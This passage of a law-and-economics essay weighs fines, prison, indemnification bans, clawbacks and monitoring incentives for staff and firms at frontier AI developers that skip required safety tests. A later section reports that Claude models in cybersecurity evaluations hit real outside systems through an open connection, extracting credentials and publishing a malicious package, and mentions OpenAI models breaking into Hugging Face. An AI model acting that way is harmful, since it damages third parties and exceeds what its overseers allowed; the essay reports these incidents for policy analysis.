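In theory, the problem disappears under a negligence rule. If the threat works, everyone complies and nobody goes to prison, so the cost of imprisonment hardly matters. The right prison sentence then depends on the offender's gain from carelessness, divided by the probability of punishment. Segerson and Tietenberg's formula also shortens the sentence to allow for the reputational loss it brings. As an American precedent, they point to the Clean Water Act, under which a merely negligent violation could, when they wrote, bring a year in prison and a fine of up to $25,000 a day for a first offence.

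In practice some people violate the rule anyway, and the state has to imprison them. Arlen and Kraakman give two further reasons why the state can't simply lengthen sentences until they deter. It must keep its harshest penalties for the worst crimes, or offenders will have no reason to stop at lesser ones. People also find it unjust when a minor offender serves a long sentence only because most others get away with it. They would probably object in the same way to a long sentence for skipping a test if the test was later run and found nothing wrong.

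### Accidents and deliberate violations

Polinsky and Shavell's model is about accidents. Even a careful worker may cause one, so everyone who takes the job risks a fine and asks for higher pay. But a release manager who skips a required test breaks the rule on purpose, which changes how much the firm should pay.

Arlen and Kraakman point out that an employee can avoid punishment for an intentional wrong by not committing it. A firm that doesn't want the wrong committed therefore has no reason to pay its staff more to cover the risk of punishment. Because the firm doesn't bear the employee's expected sanction through higher wages, subtracting that sanction from the firm's liability would leave the firm paying too little. They conclude that the firm should bear the full social cost of deliberate violations even when the state also punishes the employee.

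The argument depends on two conditions. First, courts must not punish innocent people, because staff who fear a wrongful conviction will ask for higher pay. Second, the firm must lose from the violation, because a firm that profits from it may be willing to pay staff to risk punishment.

For frontier AI, the choice between these rules makes little difference to the firm's fine. A release manager can pay at most $10 million of the $5 billion sanction calculated earlier for skipping the test, so the offset rule would lower the firm's share by at most 0.2%, which is trivial compared with the uncertainty about the danger.

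California now caps the firm's fine at $1 million. If the state added personal fines and let the firm subtract them from its own, a $10 million fine on the manager would cancel the firm's fine. This offset makes sense only where the firm would otherwise pay for the whole harm, and no American frontier law comes close to requiring that.

### How much staff at an AI developer can lose

In 1993, Polinsky and Shavell doubted that even a chief executive would be worth several million dollars, except perhaps at a very large corporation. Employees of AI developers can be much wealthier. Fore (2026), writing about Anthropic's November 2026 stock market listing in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, put the average employee's wealth at over $40 million.

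Individual holdings vary widely around averages like this, and nobody outside the company knows who holds what. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports estimates that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million each. *Anthropic IPO* (Financial Express) reports another research firm's estimate that about 2,800 current and former employees each have at least $1 million in shares they already control. The release manager's $10 million in the example is plausible for such a company and may be low for someone senior.

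An employer can most easily take back shares that have not yet vested, which the employee must still earn, usually by staying in the job. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic's employees had paper gains of $119 billion on stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. About $73 billion of this had vested, according to Financial Express. The remaining $46 billion would be $8.7 million each if split equally among the company's roughly 5,300 employees. Employees also hold restricted stock units, which are promises of shares. Most of these vest over four years, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*.

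Holdings on this scale give an AI developer far more power over its staff than the employer has in Polinsky and Shavell's example, where it could withhold only a year's wage. Their $939,000 condition would be easy to meet when the firm can withhold $8.7 million in unvested options.

An employer's power to cancel an employee's unvested shares shrinks as they vest. The vested portion of the value of Anthropic's outstanding options rose from 51% at the end of June 2026 to 61% three months later, according to figures in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. An employer that discovers a skipped test after three years may have little left to cancel, but the state could still fine the employee the full value of the vested shares. Wealth also makes dismissal less frightening, since a person with $40 million in the bank doesn't need the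 job.

Polinsky and Shavell's condition requires collectible assets of nearly $1 billion for $1 billion in property damage, the threshold in California's law. Anthropic's seven founders would meet it, since each holds more than $20 billion according to Cameron, but a release manager would not. Even the founders' combined fortunes would cover only a fraction of a $1 trillion disaster. Insurance may not cover the rest, since Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

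The state therefore cannot make staff pay for the harm, but it can try to make the violation unprofitable for them, which requires a much smaller sanction.

### What it takes to deter the release manager

If a release manager stands to gain a $2 million bonus and faces a 10% chance of discovery, a sanction must cost the manager more than $2 million / 0.10 = $20 million to deter the violation. A fine that takes the manager's entire $10 million has an expected cost of only $1 million, half the bonus, so it would not deter a manager who cares only about the average outcome.

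Polinsky and Shavell note that people who fear large losses more than that take more care and need less of a threat. Suppose the manager keeps the bonus after being caught and, as economists often assume, minds losing a given percentage of their wealth equally whether they are rich or poor. Skipping the test then gives them a 90% chance of ending up with $12 million and a 10% chance of ending up with $2 million. The manager values that gamble the same as about $10.03 million for certain. Running the test leaves them with $10 million, so they are almost indifferent, and a slightly more cautious person would run it.

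Relying on this would be unwise. Arlen and Kraakman cite evidence that a high chance of a small penalty deters people more than a low chance of a large one, even when the expected penalty is the same. If that holds for release managers, a 10% chance of ruin deters them less than the expected penalty suggests.

The state could close the gap by raising the chance of discovery. Above 20%, the $10 million fine would outweigh the bonus, and at the 40% that internal monitoring makes possible, any fine above $5 million would be enough. If the chance stayed at 10%, the state could add a prison term that the manager would pay more than $10 million to avoid. The term could be shorter if a conviction would also end the manager's career. If losing the career were half as bad for the manager as the prison term, a term the manager would pay $6.7 million to avoid would be enough.

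Cancelling unvested shares could replace prison as a deterrent. Suppose the manager has $12 million in unvested shares on top of the $10 million, and the firm cancels them if the violation comes to light. The manager would then face a 10% chance of losing $22 million, an average loss of $2.2 million, which is more than the bonus. But the employer decides whether to cancel the shares. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the employer wants careful staff because it pays for the harm they do. The developer in the example gains far more from the early release than it could owe in state fines, so it has little reason to punish the manager who made the release possible.

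## Bonuses, indemnity and insurance when the firm gains from the violation

At a 40% chance of discovery, a $10 million fine costs the release manager $4 million on average, twice the $2 million bonus for releasing early. But the firm sets the bonus, and because it gains $200 million by skipping the test, it can offer the manager $5 million or $10 million and still keep nearly all of the profit. It can do this without mentioning the test, since a large enough bonus for meeting the launch date has the same effect.

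The firm can also promise to repay the manager's fine, which is called indemnification. This costs the firm $4 million on average, the same as if the state had fined the firm another $10 million. Garoupa argues more generally that when a firm and its manager can bargain freely over pay, it hardly matters which of them the state fines, because they can shift the cost between themselves. In the example, the two fines together must exceed $500 million to deter the violation, so a $10 million fine on the manager only lowers the fine needed on the firm from $500 million to $490 million.

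Firms would find it harder to compensate a manager for the risk of prison. The firm would have to offer enough for the manager to accept the risk, which may be far more than the manager could afford to pay to avoid it. Someone with $10 million may have little use for another $100 million and still dread five years in prison. But for prison alone to deter the violation, the manager would have to turn down $200 million offered for taking a 40% chance of that sentence, and the firm could look for someone less reluctant.

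An industry ban is easier to price. If a ten-year ban would cost the manager $3 million a year in lost pay, a 40% chance of a ban has an expected cost of $12 million. The firm can easily compensate the manager for that, unless the manager also cares about the work itself.

### Fines when regulators make mistakes

Most economic models of corporate crime assume that employees break the law for their own benefit and at the firm's expense. Mullin and Snyder (2009), in *Should Firms be Allowed to Indemnify Their Employees for Sanctions?*, study the opposite case, in which the firm profits and employees take part only because the firm compensates them. Their 2005 draft, *Targeting Employees for Corporate Crime and Forbidding Their Indemnification*, gives the example of the energy company Reliant. Prosecutors alleged that a Reliant unit and four current and former executives shut down power plants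 to fake a shortage and raise electricity prices in California.

In the model, the regulator misses some violators and punishes some innocent firms. The firm cares only about average profit, while the employee dislikes risk. The firm knows the fines when it decides what to pay the employee, whether to indemnify them and whether to break the law.

Wrongful findings raise the fine needed to deter. Suppose the regulator sanctions 40% of developers that skip the test and, by mistake, 5% of those that run it. Running the test lowers the chance of a fine by only 35 percentage points, so the fine must exceed $571 million ($200 million / 0.35) to outweigh a $200 million gain from skipping it. A developer that runs the test would still expect to lose 5% of that fine, about $29 million, on every release. If a release would earn less than that, the developer will cancel it and the public will lose a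 useful product. A 5% error rate seems high for a test that either took place or did not, but it may be low for a vague duty.

Mullin and Snyder conclude that the state should usually fine the firm alone. Such a fine only moves money from the firm to the state. A fine that employees must bear themselves also exposes honest staff to a risk, and their employer has to pay them more to accept it.

### Two reasons to sanction staff as well

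The first reason is that the firm may be unable to pay. In their draft, Mullin and Snyder consider a firm with no assets except its gain from the violation. Suppose a start-up gains $6 million by skipping a test and has no other money, and its manager would agree to this for a small bonus. If the regulator catches the start-up 40% of the time, it keeps the $6 million the other 60% of the time, however large the fine.

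A $10 million fine on the manager can deter the violation. With a 40% chance of detection, the fine costs the manager $4 million on average. The start-up has money for a bonus only when it escapes detection, which happens 60% of the time, so the bonus would have to be $4 million / 0.6 = $6.7 million to offset the expected fine. That is more than the start-up gained, though a start-up that gained $200 million could afford it.

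The published article leaves this case out by assuming that the firm can pay any fine, which is realistic for the richest developers. Anthropic held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's stock market filing. That is enough to pay a $2 billion fine 65 times, but not enough to cover a $1 trillion catastrophe.

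The second reason applies even to solvent firms. A fine large enough to bankrupt the employee takes more from the guilty than from the innocent, because the guilty have received a bonus. Suppose the state takes everything the manager owns, including any bonus. A manager who cares only about the average outcome would want $6.7 million to accept a 40% chance of this, but only about $530,000 to accept the 5% chance that comes with running the test. The threat therefore costs a guilty firm almost 13 times as much as an honest one, compared with only eight times as much for a fine on the firm.

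A personal fine of this kind can help when the fine needed on the firm would otherwise drive honest firms out of business. It adds little in the example, where $6.7 million is about 3% of the firm's gain. Mullin and Snyder also find it worthwhile only in limited circumstances.

The state doesn't need to ban indemnification for either purpose. A bankrupt firm couldn't repay its employee's fine, and a solvent firm wouldn't want to if the fine were ruinous. If the fine were $1 billion, indemnifying the manager would cost a guilty firm $400 million on average, while a $6.7 million bonus would be enough to compensate the manager for the risk of bankruptcy.

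### The case for banning indemnification

The legal scholars Christopher Stone (1980) and Reinier Kraakman (1984) suggested that a ban would make it more expensive for firms to recruit staff into a violation. The argument is that a ban should hurt guilty firms most because courts convict them more often. Both also recognised that a ban would leave the staff of honest firms exposed to mistaken convictions.

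Some American securities regulators wanted to restrict indemnification. In 2003, William Donaldson, then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), called it bad public policy for companies to cover penalties imposed on their officers. The SEC made some defendants give up indemnification and insurance for their fines as a condition of settling. Commissioner Harvey Goldschmid argued that deterrence required this because wrongdoers should not get the money back. Stanley Sporkin, a former SEC official, thought the agency was going too far.

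Mullin and Snyder agree that a ban makes violations more expensive, but show that it raises costs proportionally more for honest firms. The table shows this for a $10 million fine on the release manager. As before, we assume that the manager has $10 million and minds losing a given percentage of their wealth equally whether rich or poor. Under a ban, the firm can compensate the manager only through higher pay, which the manager receives whether fined or not.

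| | Firm skips the test | Firm runs the test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a sanction | 40% | 5% |
| Average cost of repaying the fine | $4.0 million | $0.5 million |
| Extra pay needed under a ban | $5.3 million | $1.2 million |
| Increase caused by the ban | 32% | 137% |

Extra pay is a wasteful way to cover a rare loss, because most of it goes to managers who are never fined. The state could get the same deterrence more cheaply by fining the firm $11.7 million and the manager nothing. The difference in cost between skipping and running the test would still be $4.1 million, but an honest firm's expected loss would fall from $1.2 million to $0.6 million.

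This comparison assumes that the state can raise the fine on the firm. The American frontier AI laws cap that fine at $1 million to $3 million, so a ban on indemnification could add deterrence that the firm's fine cannot. But the ban would raise the cost of the violation by only $1.3 million, against a gain of $200 million, so it is a poor substitute for higher fines on the firm.

### Evidence against the employer

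Mullin and Snyder find one case in which a ban is useful. Suppose a regulator investigates 40% of the developers that skip the test but can prove only half the cases without inside help. Ignoring wrongful findings, the chance of a sanction is 20%, and the fine on the firm must exceed $1 billion to deter skipping the test. If an employee's evidence would prove every case, the chance rises to 40% and the fine need only exceed $500 million.

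The state can get this evidence by fining the employee a small amount and cancelling the fine if they cooperate. In the model, only employees of guilty firms have evidence to offer, so honest firms are no more likely to be convicted. But if the firm has promised to repay the fine, the employee gains nothing by cooperating. Repaying a small fine costs the firm almost nothing, so the state has to forbid repayment. The same reasoning applies to employees who refuse to cover up evidence or who keep monitoring systems running, if prosecutors can verify that they did so.

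A small fine is enough in the model because the employee has no other reason to stay silent. A release manager who would lose $12 million in unvested shares by testifying has a strong reason to stay silent. The fine would have to be much larger to outweigh that loss, which would put honest staff at greater risk. The threat of prison could also persuade the manager to testify, and it would work without a ban on indemnity because a company cannot serve an employee's sentence.

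### What companies may repay

Company law already limits indemnity. Most American corporations are incorporated in Delaware, where a company may indemnify people only if they acted in good faith and reasonably believed they were not acting against its interests, according to Zuckerman Spaeder's *Aleynikov v Goldman and Indemnification*. In a criminal case, they must also have had no reasonable cause to believe their conduct was unlawful. A release manager who knowingly skipped a compulsory test would probably not qualify, but if the rule required only "adequate" testing, a manager who honestly thought one week was enough might qualify.

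Stone doubted that such limits work in practice. Some federal crimes require little or no proof of intent, and under state laws a conviction does not by itself create a presumption of bad faith. Mullin and Snyder add in their draft that companies don't have to report these payments to the authorities, and that the lawyer handling the case may work for the company.

California's labour code requires employers to indemnify employees for losses that result directly from doing their jobs, according to the insurance broker Woodruff Sawyer. Legislators who want employees to pay their own fines would be wise to say so in the statute.

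The American law against bribing foreign officials already forbids a company to pay its directors' or officers' fines, directly or indirectly (Law Journal Newsletters, 2010). The ban does not cover their legal defense costs, so companies may pay those where state law allows.

Companies often advance legal costs during a case, in exchange for a promise to repay the money if the person turns out not to be entitled to it. In high-profile American securities fraud trials of the 2000s, senior executives ran up legal fees of $15 million to $70 million. A release manager with $10 million could not afford such a defence, even if innocent. A law that stopped companies from advancing legal costs would therefore punish people before any verdict, which is a good reason to ban companies only from reimbursing fines.

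### Directors' and officers' insurance

Companies also buy insurance that covers directors and officers for legal costs, settlements and some penalties. In a 2002 survey cited by Mullin and Snyder, 98% of American firms with more than 500 shareholders had it. State laws forbid cover for wilful crimes, but most settlements involve no admission of wrongdoing, so an insurer can often pay unless the settlement forbids it. An outside insurer may check more carefully than the employer whether the person acted in good faith, particularly if the employer profited from the violation.

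Few directors and officers policies explicitly exclude AI so far, according to panellists quoted in Intelligent Insurer's *D&O market holds off on AI exclusions, but silent coverage gaps loom* (2026), but that may be changing. The insurer Berkley has introduced what it calls "absolute" AI exclusions in such policies, according to the legal blog Policyholder Pulse. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that such exclusions will spread from general liability insurance, which covers injuries and property damage. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for that type of policy across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Older exclusions, such as those for cyber incidents, may also block claims involving AI, according to the same article.

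If staff at a rich developer lost their insurance, the company could pay instead, so they would not necessarily be exposed. OpenAI had secured only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025 and was considering setting aside investors' money for claims, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Staff are most exposed when the company is insolvent or the law forbids it to indemnify them.

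### Deferred pay, clawbacks and forfeited shares

Pay can also discourage violations. A company can defer a bonus for several years, cancel shares that have not yet vested (forfeiture), or demand back money it has already paid (a clawback).

Deferring the bonus is not enough on its own. If the manager loses the $2 million bonus only when the violation is discovered, and the chance of discovery is 40%, the manager still gains $1.2 million on average. The manager must also have other pay at stake, such as unvested shares.

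The chance of forfeiture also depends on when the shares vest. If the 40% chance of discovery is spread evenly over four years, shares that vest after two years have only a 20% chance of being forfeited. A clawback can still apply after the shares vest, but the company then has to recover money that the manager may have spent.

A firm that profits from the violation could grant employees new shares to replace any that a regulator made it cancel, so the regulator would also have to ban replacements. Like a ban on indemnification, this would lead honest staff to want higher pay to cover the risk of having their shares cancelled by mistake.

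American stock exchanges set a partial precedent in 2023, when they began requiring listed companies to recover executives' bonuses that were based on misstated accounts and barred the companies from compensating the executives for the loss. The rule would not apply to the release manager's bonus, because skipping a safety test does not misstate the accounts.

State fines and pay forfeited to the employer both come out of the manager's wealth. Garoupa shows that if the state takes all of it, the firm has nothing left to withhold. A firm that wants to prevent violations may then have to weaken its performance incentives, which also discourages useful work. This is a reason for the state to leave some of the manager's pay for the employer to withhold, but only if the firm's own fine is large enough to make it want to prevent violations.

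## How staff liability changes the firm's incentive to monitor

A fine large enough to make a firm want compliance can also make it reluctant to find out whether its staff comply. Arlen (1994) identified this problem in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*. Monitoring deters some employees by making discovery more likely, but it also exposes the violations that still happen, for which the firm is fined. If those added fines exceed what the firm saves through deterrence, it saves money by not monitoring.

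Suppose the developer tells its release managers to run the test, but they skip it before 30% of releases to earn the bonus. The state fines the firm $2 billion for each violation it discovers. If the firm doesn't monitor its staff, the state discovers 10% of violations, so the firm expects to pay 0.30 × 0.10 × $2 billion = $60 million in fines per release.

Monitoring raises the chance of discovery to 40%. But the firm can do little to punish a wealthy manager beyond dismissal, so suppose the violation rate falls only to 24%. The firm then expects to pay 0.24 × 0.40 × $2 billion = $192 million in fines per release. That is $132 million more than it would pay without monitoring, before the cost of auditors or software. The public would still benefit from monitoring, because if a skipped test does $500 million of expected harm, as estimated earlier, cutting the violation rate by six percentage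 points prevents $30 million of harm per release.

A bigger fine strengthens the firm's incentive not to monitor. With a $4 billion fine, the firm would expect to pay $120 million without monitoring and $384 million with it. Because monitoring makes discovery four times as likely, it reduces the firm's expected fines only if violations fall by more than three-quarters, from 30% to below 7.5%. That break-even rate is the same whatever the size of the fine. The violation rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

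### Adding a personal sanction

Now suppose the state also fines managers $10 million if they are caught skipping the test. The expected fine outweighs the bonus at a monitored firm, where the chance of discovery is 40%, but not at an unmonitored firm, where it is 10%. Managers at an unmonitored firm therefore still skip the test 30% of the time, while most managers at a monitored firm will run it. A few may misjudge the odds, so assume that violations there fall to 5%.

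| | Violation rate | Chance of discovery | Firm's expected fines per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 30% | 10% | $60 million |
| Monitoring, only the firm liable | 24% | 40% | $192 million |
| Monitoring, manager also liable | 5% | 40% | $40 million |

Monitoring now saves the firm $20 million per release, so the firm will monitor if doing so costs less than that. If violations fell only to 10%, the firm would expect to pay $80 million and would still prefer not to monitor.

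A harsher personal sanction deters more managers from skipping tests, but it can again remove the firm's incentive to monitor. Suppose managers fear prison so much that they skip only 8% of tests even when the chance of discovery is 10%. Without monitoring, the firm then expects to pay $16 million in fines, and monitoring would save it money only if it cut skipped tests below 2%.

The calculation so far leaves out the firm's gain of $200 million from each skipped test. With a 10% chance of discovery, a $2 billion fine cancels that gain, so the firm loses nothing on average when a manager skips the test. With the gain included, monitoring that cuts violations from 30% to 5% is worth its cost only if the fine exceeds $5 billion. Personal sanctions can therefore make monitoring worthwhile for a firm that already loses from violations, but they don't give a firm a reason to stop violations it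 profits from.

Both effects are tiny under California's $1 million maximum fine. Monitoring that cuts violations to 24% would raise the firm's expected fines from $30,000 to $96,000 per release. A developer that avoids monitoring is probably less worried about the extra $66,000 than about something else, such as lawsuits or bad publicity.

### Preventing violations and finding them

Monitoring is only one way a firm can address misconduct. Arlen and Kraakman distinguish preventive measures, which make a violation harder or less rewarding, from policing measures, which make punishment more likely. A software lock that blocks a release until someone uploads the test results is a preventive measure, while policing includes reading logs, investigating suspicions and reporting violations to the state.

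Strict liability on the firm encourages it to prevent violations. If the lock alone cuts violations from 30% to 24%, the chance of discovery stays at 10% and the firm's expected fines fall from $60 million to $48 million. Arlen showed that policing can raise the firm's fines, so strict liability may discourage policing.

A firm also has reason not to investigate and report a violation that has already happened, because it can no longer prevent the violation and could be fined. Managers who expect the firm not to follow through will ignore its promise to investigate. Arlen and Kraakman point out that corporate liability can make the promise believable if the firm would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it.

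The law could instead hold the firm liable only if it neglected a duty to monitor, investigate or report. A firm that fulfils these duties then pays nothing, which removes the penalty for monitoring. But its managers still skip 24% of tests, causing $120 million of expected harm per release. Because the firm pays for none of this harm, it will release more models than it would if it did. It also has no reason to install the lock unless the law specifically requires it.

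Arlen and Kraakman conclude that the most widely useful rule is a composite of the two, with a high penalty that the state reduces for firms that monitor and report. In the example, a firm that pays $2 billion if it doesn't monitor would break even on monitoring if its reduced fine were $625 million, because 0.24 × 0.40 × $625 million = $60 million. If monitoring cost $10 million per release, the break-even fine would be about $520 million.

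They would limit the reduction, however, so that a firm that has done everything required still pays the harm divided by the probability of discovery. If the harm is $500 million, the fine is $1.25 billion for a firm that monitors and $5 billion for one that does not. Each skipped test then costs the firm $500 million on average, whether or not it monitors. Monitoring lowers its expected fines from $150 million to $120 million per release, and the $30 million it saves equals the harm it prevents. After subtracting the $200 million the firm would have gained from each violation prevented, monitoring leaves it $18 million better off per release.

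Setting these fines requires good estimates of the harm and both probabilities, which AI regulators don't have. A rougher version is still possible, since the main requirement is that the reduction outweighs the violations that monitoring exposes.

American law had moved partway towards such a regime when Arlen and Kraakman wrote. Federal sentencing guidelines from 1991 reduced fines for companies that had carried out certain compliance duties. By the end of 1996, at least 18 states had given companies some form of environmental audit privilege, which limits the use of a company's own audits as evidence against it. Arlen and Kraakman found both flawed because neither gave firms enough reason to monitor, investigate and report.

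### Penalties that a firm cannot survive

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen went out of business after a court convicted it in 2002 of destroying documents about its client Enron. Its 28,000 American employees lost their jobs, and three years later the Supreme Court overturned the conviction. *Corporate Crime and Deterrence* (Hamdani and Klement, 2008) argues that the threat of ruin can lead firms to monitor their staff less closely, because a firm that already faces ruin for one violation can't be punished further for others.

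Suppose a firm worth $1 billion has 100 employees, each with a 5% chance of committing a violation that the state discovers. If one conviction ruins the firm, its chance of surviving is 0.95^100, or 0.6%. A compliance programme that halves each employee's chance of a discovered violation raises the firm's chance of survival to only 8%. The programme is worth about $74 million to the owners, so they wouldn't pay $100 million for it.

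With a $100 million fine for each violation instead, the firm would expect five fines without the programme and two and a half with it. The programme would save $250 million, so the firm would buy it. The fine is a tenth of the firm's value, yet it gives the firm more than three times as much reason to prevent violations.

The result depends on how many violations the firm expects. If only one employee could break the rule, the programme would be worth $25 million under the threat of ruin and $2.5 million under the fine. Hamdani and Klement accept that severe penalties sometimes work well, but expect them to fail in decentralised organisations where individual wrongdoers are hard to identify, which is where the state most needs the firm's help.

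They find a related effect among partners in law and accounting firms, who own the business and could also commit the violation. A partner who expects a colleague's misconduct to ruin the firm has less to lose by committing misconduct too. Many staff at AI developers are in a partly similar position because they own large amounts of company stock. An engineer who thinks another team will ruin the company anyway has less reason to protect its value.

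Hamdani and Klement therefore prefer purely financial penalties and would reserve criminal liability for firms where wrongdoing is widespread. The difference may be slight for a small developer. A company just above Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold might not survive either a $5 billion fine or the reduced fine of $1.25 billion, so the reduction would give it little reason to monitor.

### Leniency that firms have to earn

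Reducing penalties carries the opposite danger, that firms get the discount without doing anything useful. The legal scholar Coffee (2022), in *Crime and the Corporation*, thinks this is already happening under American law. Courts give generous sentencing credits for compliance plans that failed, companies rarely report their own misconduct, and corporate fines, even record ones, seldom move share prices. Coffee concedes that there is no conclusive evidence on deterrence, mainly because nobody knows how many violations remain undiscovered.

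Coffee still wants to hold companies liable, because a liable company has a stronger reason to monitor its staff and turn in those responsible. But the state should reward only objective conduct that deters violations. An AI developer could earn credit for keeping complete test logs, giving outside auditors access to them and reporting a skipped test within days, but not for having a written policy and an annual training video.

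A discount should also depend on whether the firm found and reported the violation, rather than on the absence of violations. Managers in the example skip 24% of tests even when the firm monitors. If each violation were treated as proof that monitoring had failed, the firm would never receive the discount that makes monitoring worthwhile.

### What the Justice Department rewards

The US Justice Department adopted its first department-wide leniency policy for companies on March 10, 2026, covering nearly all corporate crime except antitrust cases. If a company reports its own misconduct, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, prosecutors will normally decline to charge it, unless there are aggravating circumstances such as a serious earlier offence. Cooperation includes telling prosecutors where each fact came from, making staff available for interviews and disciplining those responsible,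 according to National Law Review's *DOJ Issues New Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026).

Mondaq's *U.S. DOJ Releases New Uniform Corporate Enforcement Policy* explains that the policy gives no leniency to individuals and continues to stress their accountability. In effect, a company earns its own leniency partly by supplying evidence against its staff. That can make personal sanctions more likely, which makes monitoring a better deterrent. But it also gives the company a reason to blame an employee it can easily replace.

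A company that cooperates and fixes the problem but doesn't qualify for the full benefit, perhaps because it reported too late, can still receive a fine 50% to 75% lower. The Criminal Division's previous policy offered a flat 75% reduction to companies that reported themselves but had aggravating circumstances, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Doubles Down And Commits To Department‑Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. In the example, a 75% cut reduces a $2 billion fine to $500 million, so a firm that monitors would expect to pay $48 million per release, less than the $60 million it would expect to pay if it didn't monitor. A 50% cut leaves a $1 billion fine and an expected cost of $96 million. A firm that can't predict which discount it will get may therefore decide not to monitor.

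When prosecutors decline to charge a company, it must still give up its profits from the misconduct and compensate victims. If a skipped test hurt nobody, the developer would return only its $200 million gain, and only if the violation was discovered. Leniency on these terms encourages monitoring, but it can't deter a firm that wanted the violation. Such a firm might not qualify for leniency, however. In October 2026, the Justice Department's fraud division told its prosecutors to give great weight to management's knowledge or involvement when deciding on charges, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Issues Corporate Enforcement Directive*.

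The policy applies only to federal crimes, and skipping a safety test is not one. A developer that broke only California's frontier act would face a civil suit from the state's attorney general, who is not bound by federal promises of leniency. The policy would matter more if Congress passed the Hawley–Murphy bill, which would create new crimes for developers.

On December 3, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors should judge compliance programmes at companies that develop or use AI. Prosecutors may credit a programme that devotes suitable attention and resources to the risks, even if it fails to prevent misconduct. Detecting a violation in time to fix and report it can be strong evidence that the programme worked, according to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026). This addresses Arlen's problem, though the guidance doesn't guarantee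 any particular discount.

Prosecutors will also ask whether a company's records reliably show what its people and its AI systems did. According to Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI*, one choice they should examine is "zero data retention", an arrangement under which a model's provider does not store prompts and answers. The DOJ guidance does not require companies to keep records. But a company that avoids evidence by keeping no records may now find it harder to show that its compliance programme works.

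### When liable staff resist

Personal sanctions help in the example because managers fear discovery, but the same fear gives them reason to obstruct the monitoring. A manager who could lose $10 million or go to prison may oppose new logging systems, hire a lawyer and refuse to speak to the company's investigators. Innocent colleagues may do the same because they can't be sure an investigator will believe them. They have even more reason to be cautious if their employer can reduce its own fine by identifying a culprit.

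If resistance lowers the chance of discovery at a monitored firm from 40% to 15%, the manager's expected fine falls to $1.5 million, less than the $2 million bonus, and violations may return to 30%. The firm then expects to pay 0.30 × 0.15 × $2 billion = $90 million per release, compared with $60 million if it doesn't monitor, so it stops monitoring.

How far staff could obstruct an investigation depends on the evidence it needs. The company can check automatic logs to see whether a test ran, and it needs no one's cooperation to do so. Logs are less useful for finding out why a manager shortened a test or whether an engineer had raised concerns in conversation, so investigators need people to talk. A company can dismiss employees who refuse and cancel their unvested shares, but someone who fears prison may still refuse.

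No study has measured this resistance at AI developers. It is a prediction from their incentives, and the prediction is strongest where staff can't tell in advance what counts as a violation.

### Anthropic's review of its own tests

A developer can learn a lot from its own logs, as Anthropic did in July 2026. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic checked whether its Claude models had done anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which uncovered three intrusions into outside organisations' systems. Anthropic had not noticed the intrusions before the review, and neither had the two victims it was initially able to reach.

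The models were doing hacking exercises against fictional targets. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude extracted credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour.

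Anthropic started its search on July 23, had found all three intrusions by the next day, and published its account on July 30. When AI can read logs this fast, the effort of searching often deters a company less than the consequences of what it might find.

Large fines would have changed that calculation. Suppose each intrusion carried a $2 billion fine, outsiders would have discovered 10% of intrusions without the search, and the company would have reported any it found. If its lawyers put the chance of finding one at 20%, the search would have raised its expected fines by 0.20 × 0.90 × $2 billion = $360 million. The search couldn't undo past intrusions, so it would have benefited the company only by preventing new ones and earning it any credit given for honesty.

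With California's $1 million maximum, the same search would have raised expected fines by only $180,000. Even that may be too high, because a legal analysis cited by Tech Policy Press found that the new state AI laws arguably didn't require anyone to report the Hugging Face attack. Meta disclosed a similar incident in August. Low penalties may have made these companies more willing to look for incidents and publish them, although nobody can count the developers that found something and kept quiet.

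Personal sanctions would probably have slowed the investigation. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that built the exercises, and acknowledged that both companies could have checked internet access and read the logs more carefully. It called its review a "blameless postmortem", which looks for faults in a system without blaming individuals. If the engineers who set up the tests had faced fines or prison, each admission could have become evidence against one of them, and their lawyers would presumably have advised silence.

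Openness mattered again in August, when Anthropic found a fourth intrusion, dating from January, while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator. Its first search had missed some of the relevant logs. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. According to Anthropic, METR's agreement for its own investigation gives it access to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. Staff at risk of prosecution might have refused to take part.

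The company also revised its explanation after further tests. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to behave as intended. It later concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. A company that feared prosecution might have kept to its first, less damaging explanation.

Anthropic did not look for intrusions promptly even though it faced no large penalties. The first known intrusion happened in January, and the company began its search in July, two days after a competitor's disclosure. A high fine with a steep reduction for firms that regularly review their logs would have given it a reason to start earlier.

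## Concealment, self-reporting and whistleblowing

Besides resisting an investigation, the release manager can hide the violation itself. With a 40% chance of discovery, a $5 million fine cancels the $2 million bonus. If the manager can halve that chance to 20%, perhaps by never mentioning the reason for the early release in an email, the fine must rise to $10 million, which is everything the manager owns.

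The larger fine also gives the manager more reason to hide a violation. Halving the chance of discovery saves an average of $1 million when the fine is $5 million, and $2 million when it is $10 million. In *Detection Avoidance*, Sanchirico (2006) states the general principle that punishing an act discourages it but also encourages those who still commit it to spend more on not getting caught.

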